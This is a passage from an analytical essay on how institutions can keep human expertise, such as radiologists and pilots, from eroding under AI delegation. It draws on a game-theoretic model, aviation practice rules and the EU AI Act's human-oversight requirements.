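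If a regulator requires too much restraint, institutions waste some money until the rule changes, but if it requires too little, changing the rule may not reverse the loss. This favours starting with a generous margin and reducing it as evidence comes in. However, restraint also affects people outside these institutions. Patients may wait longer for a scan, or receive a worse reading if juniors work without AI as a backup. The game does not include these harms.

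### Requiring practice and paying for training

Aviation shows how a minimum of human practice can work. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, after finding an increase in manual flying errors. The advice wasn't binding, and in 2016 a government inspector reported that the agency was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. US rules do require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days. An airliner must also have at least two pilots, so airlines still need new pilots even though automation does most of the flying.

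Practice requirements maintain the skill of existing pilots, while the staffing rule helps sustain the training of new ones. A hospital could similarly maintain its radiologists' skill by having them read some scans unaided each month, but this alone wouldn't produce any new radiologists.

How much practice to require is harder to decide. In the simulation from *The enrichment paradox*, making people do 20% of tasks without AI still left them with less than half their original skill. Huang and Vishnoi's model suggests that timing matters too, because early independent practice can lead to lasting skill, while early delegation can prevent it. A regulator who can require only limited hours of unaided practice should probably assign most of them to juniors.

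How institutions divide the practice among themselves also matters. With a shared stock, only the average counts in the model, so nine institutions that restrain fully have the same effect as a rule that makes all 20 practise at a level of 0.52. The advantage of the rule is that no institution can leave the practice to others. With separate stocks and increasing returns, eight institutions that restrain fully preserve 0.38 of total capacity, but if all 20 shared the same amount of practice equally, each would fall just below the tipping point and lose all its capacity.

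Funded training posts work by lowering *c*. If restraint costs 0.2*b* and the threshold is as uncertain as before, an institution gains about 0.06*b* from restraint before costs, so it needs a subsidy of about 0.14*b*. Subsidizing 15 institutions would cost 2.1*b* a year, and the benefit to all 20 institutions would be 12.8*b*. But the first few would gain nothing until others joined, so the government would have to cover their full cost at the start or get all 15 to sign up together.

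Measures that raise the stock don't necessarily lower the number of institutions that must exercise restraint. Battu distinguishes limiting AI use, redesigning AI tools, protecting practice, and investing in apprenticeships and retraining, because each acts on a different part of the model. The table shows what several measures would do if nine institutions already exercised restraint.

| Measure | Long-run stock | Critical number |
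|---|---|---|
| No further measure | 0.64 | 9 |
| Three more institutions restrain | 0.80 | 9 |
| AI users keep practice at 0.40 instead of 0.25 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Better teaching builds skill a quarter faster | 0.76 | 7 |
| One-off hiring of experts from abroad | 0.64 | 9 |

Adding three institutions has almost the same effect on the stock as a practice rule for AI users. But the practice rule also means that four of the nine institutions could drop out without causing a collapse. AI tools that ask for the user's own diagnosis first could achieve the same thing if they kept people practising. Hiring experts from abroad raises the stock at once, but it then drifts back to 0.64 because training hasn't changed.

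### Rebuilding after a loss

One-off hiring becomes much more valuable once the stock has fallen below its minimum. In Battu's model, society must then add experts, or temporarily improve training or slow the loss of skill.

Suppose a profession that could have 1,000 experts has only 40 left. If all 20 institutions practice restraint, the profession needs about 46 experts to start recovering, so seven more would be enough. If only nine do, it needs about 361 and would have to find more than 320. Money spent on recruiting would be wasted unless most institutions also gave the recruits and their trainees work to do by hand.

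Better training could be an alternative to adding seven recruits. If all 20 institutions exercised restraint and practice built skill twice as fast, the minimum number of experts would drop to about 23, and the existing 40 would begin to replace themselves. The faster training would have to last a little over one unit of the model's time, until the number of experts passed 46. Without practice, a profession would lose 63% of its skill in about that time, so this could mean years of intensive teaching by a few dozen people.

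These numbers make recovery look more precise than it would be. With 40 experts, the retirement of one gifted teacher or a dispute at one training centre could decide whether recovery succeeds. The British breech teams had trouble recruiting and training proficient staff even though specialists were still available. Prevention also lets a regulator act while there are still plenty of teachers to ask what they need.

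### What the EU's AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, stay alert to the temptation to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent and trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border control and asylum.

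Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Gaube and colleagues similarly stress that organisations have to designate and train people for oversight. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

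Neither article requires an organisation to train successors, keep juniors practising without AI, or test whether its overseers can still do the work unaided. A hospital can comply by hiring a radiologist that another hospital trained. In the 20-institution game, all 20 could comply for years while only eight exercised restraint, until too few competent people were left to hire.

The legal requirements may help indirectly by giving organisations a reason to pay for competent overseers, and higher pay could attract students. But competence is open to interpretation. If regulators accept a short course on using the AI system as proof of it, the law will create demand for people who have taken the course rather than people who can read a scan.

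Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in one annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A radiologist who becomes an overseer in August 2028 after ten years of training would have started in 2018. The law will therefore rely at first on people who learned before AI could do much of their work, and it could appear successful for a long time after training had failed.

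Adding a duty to train would be politically difficult. The EU postponed these requirements in a package to reduce the burden on business, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. National governments and professional bodies may be better placed to act, since many already fund training posts and set the requirements for qualifying. Without changing the AI Act, they could require a number of unaided cases for each licence and charge employers that don't teach.
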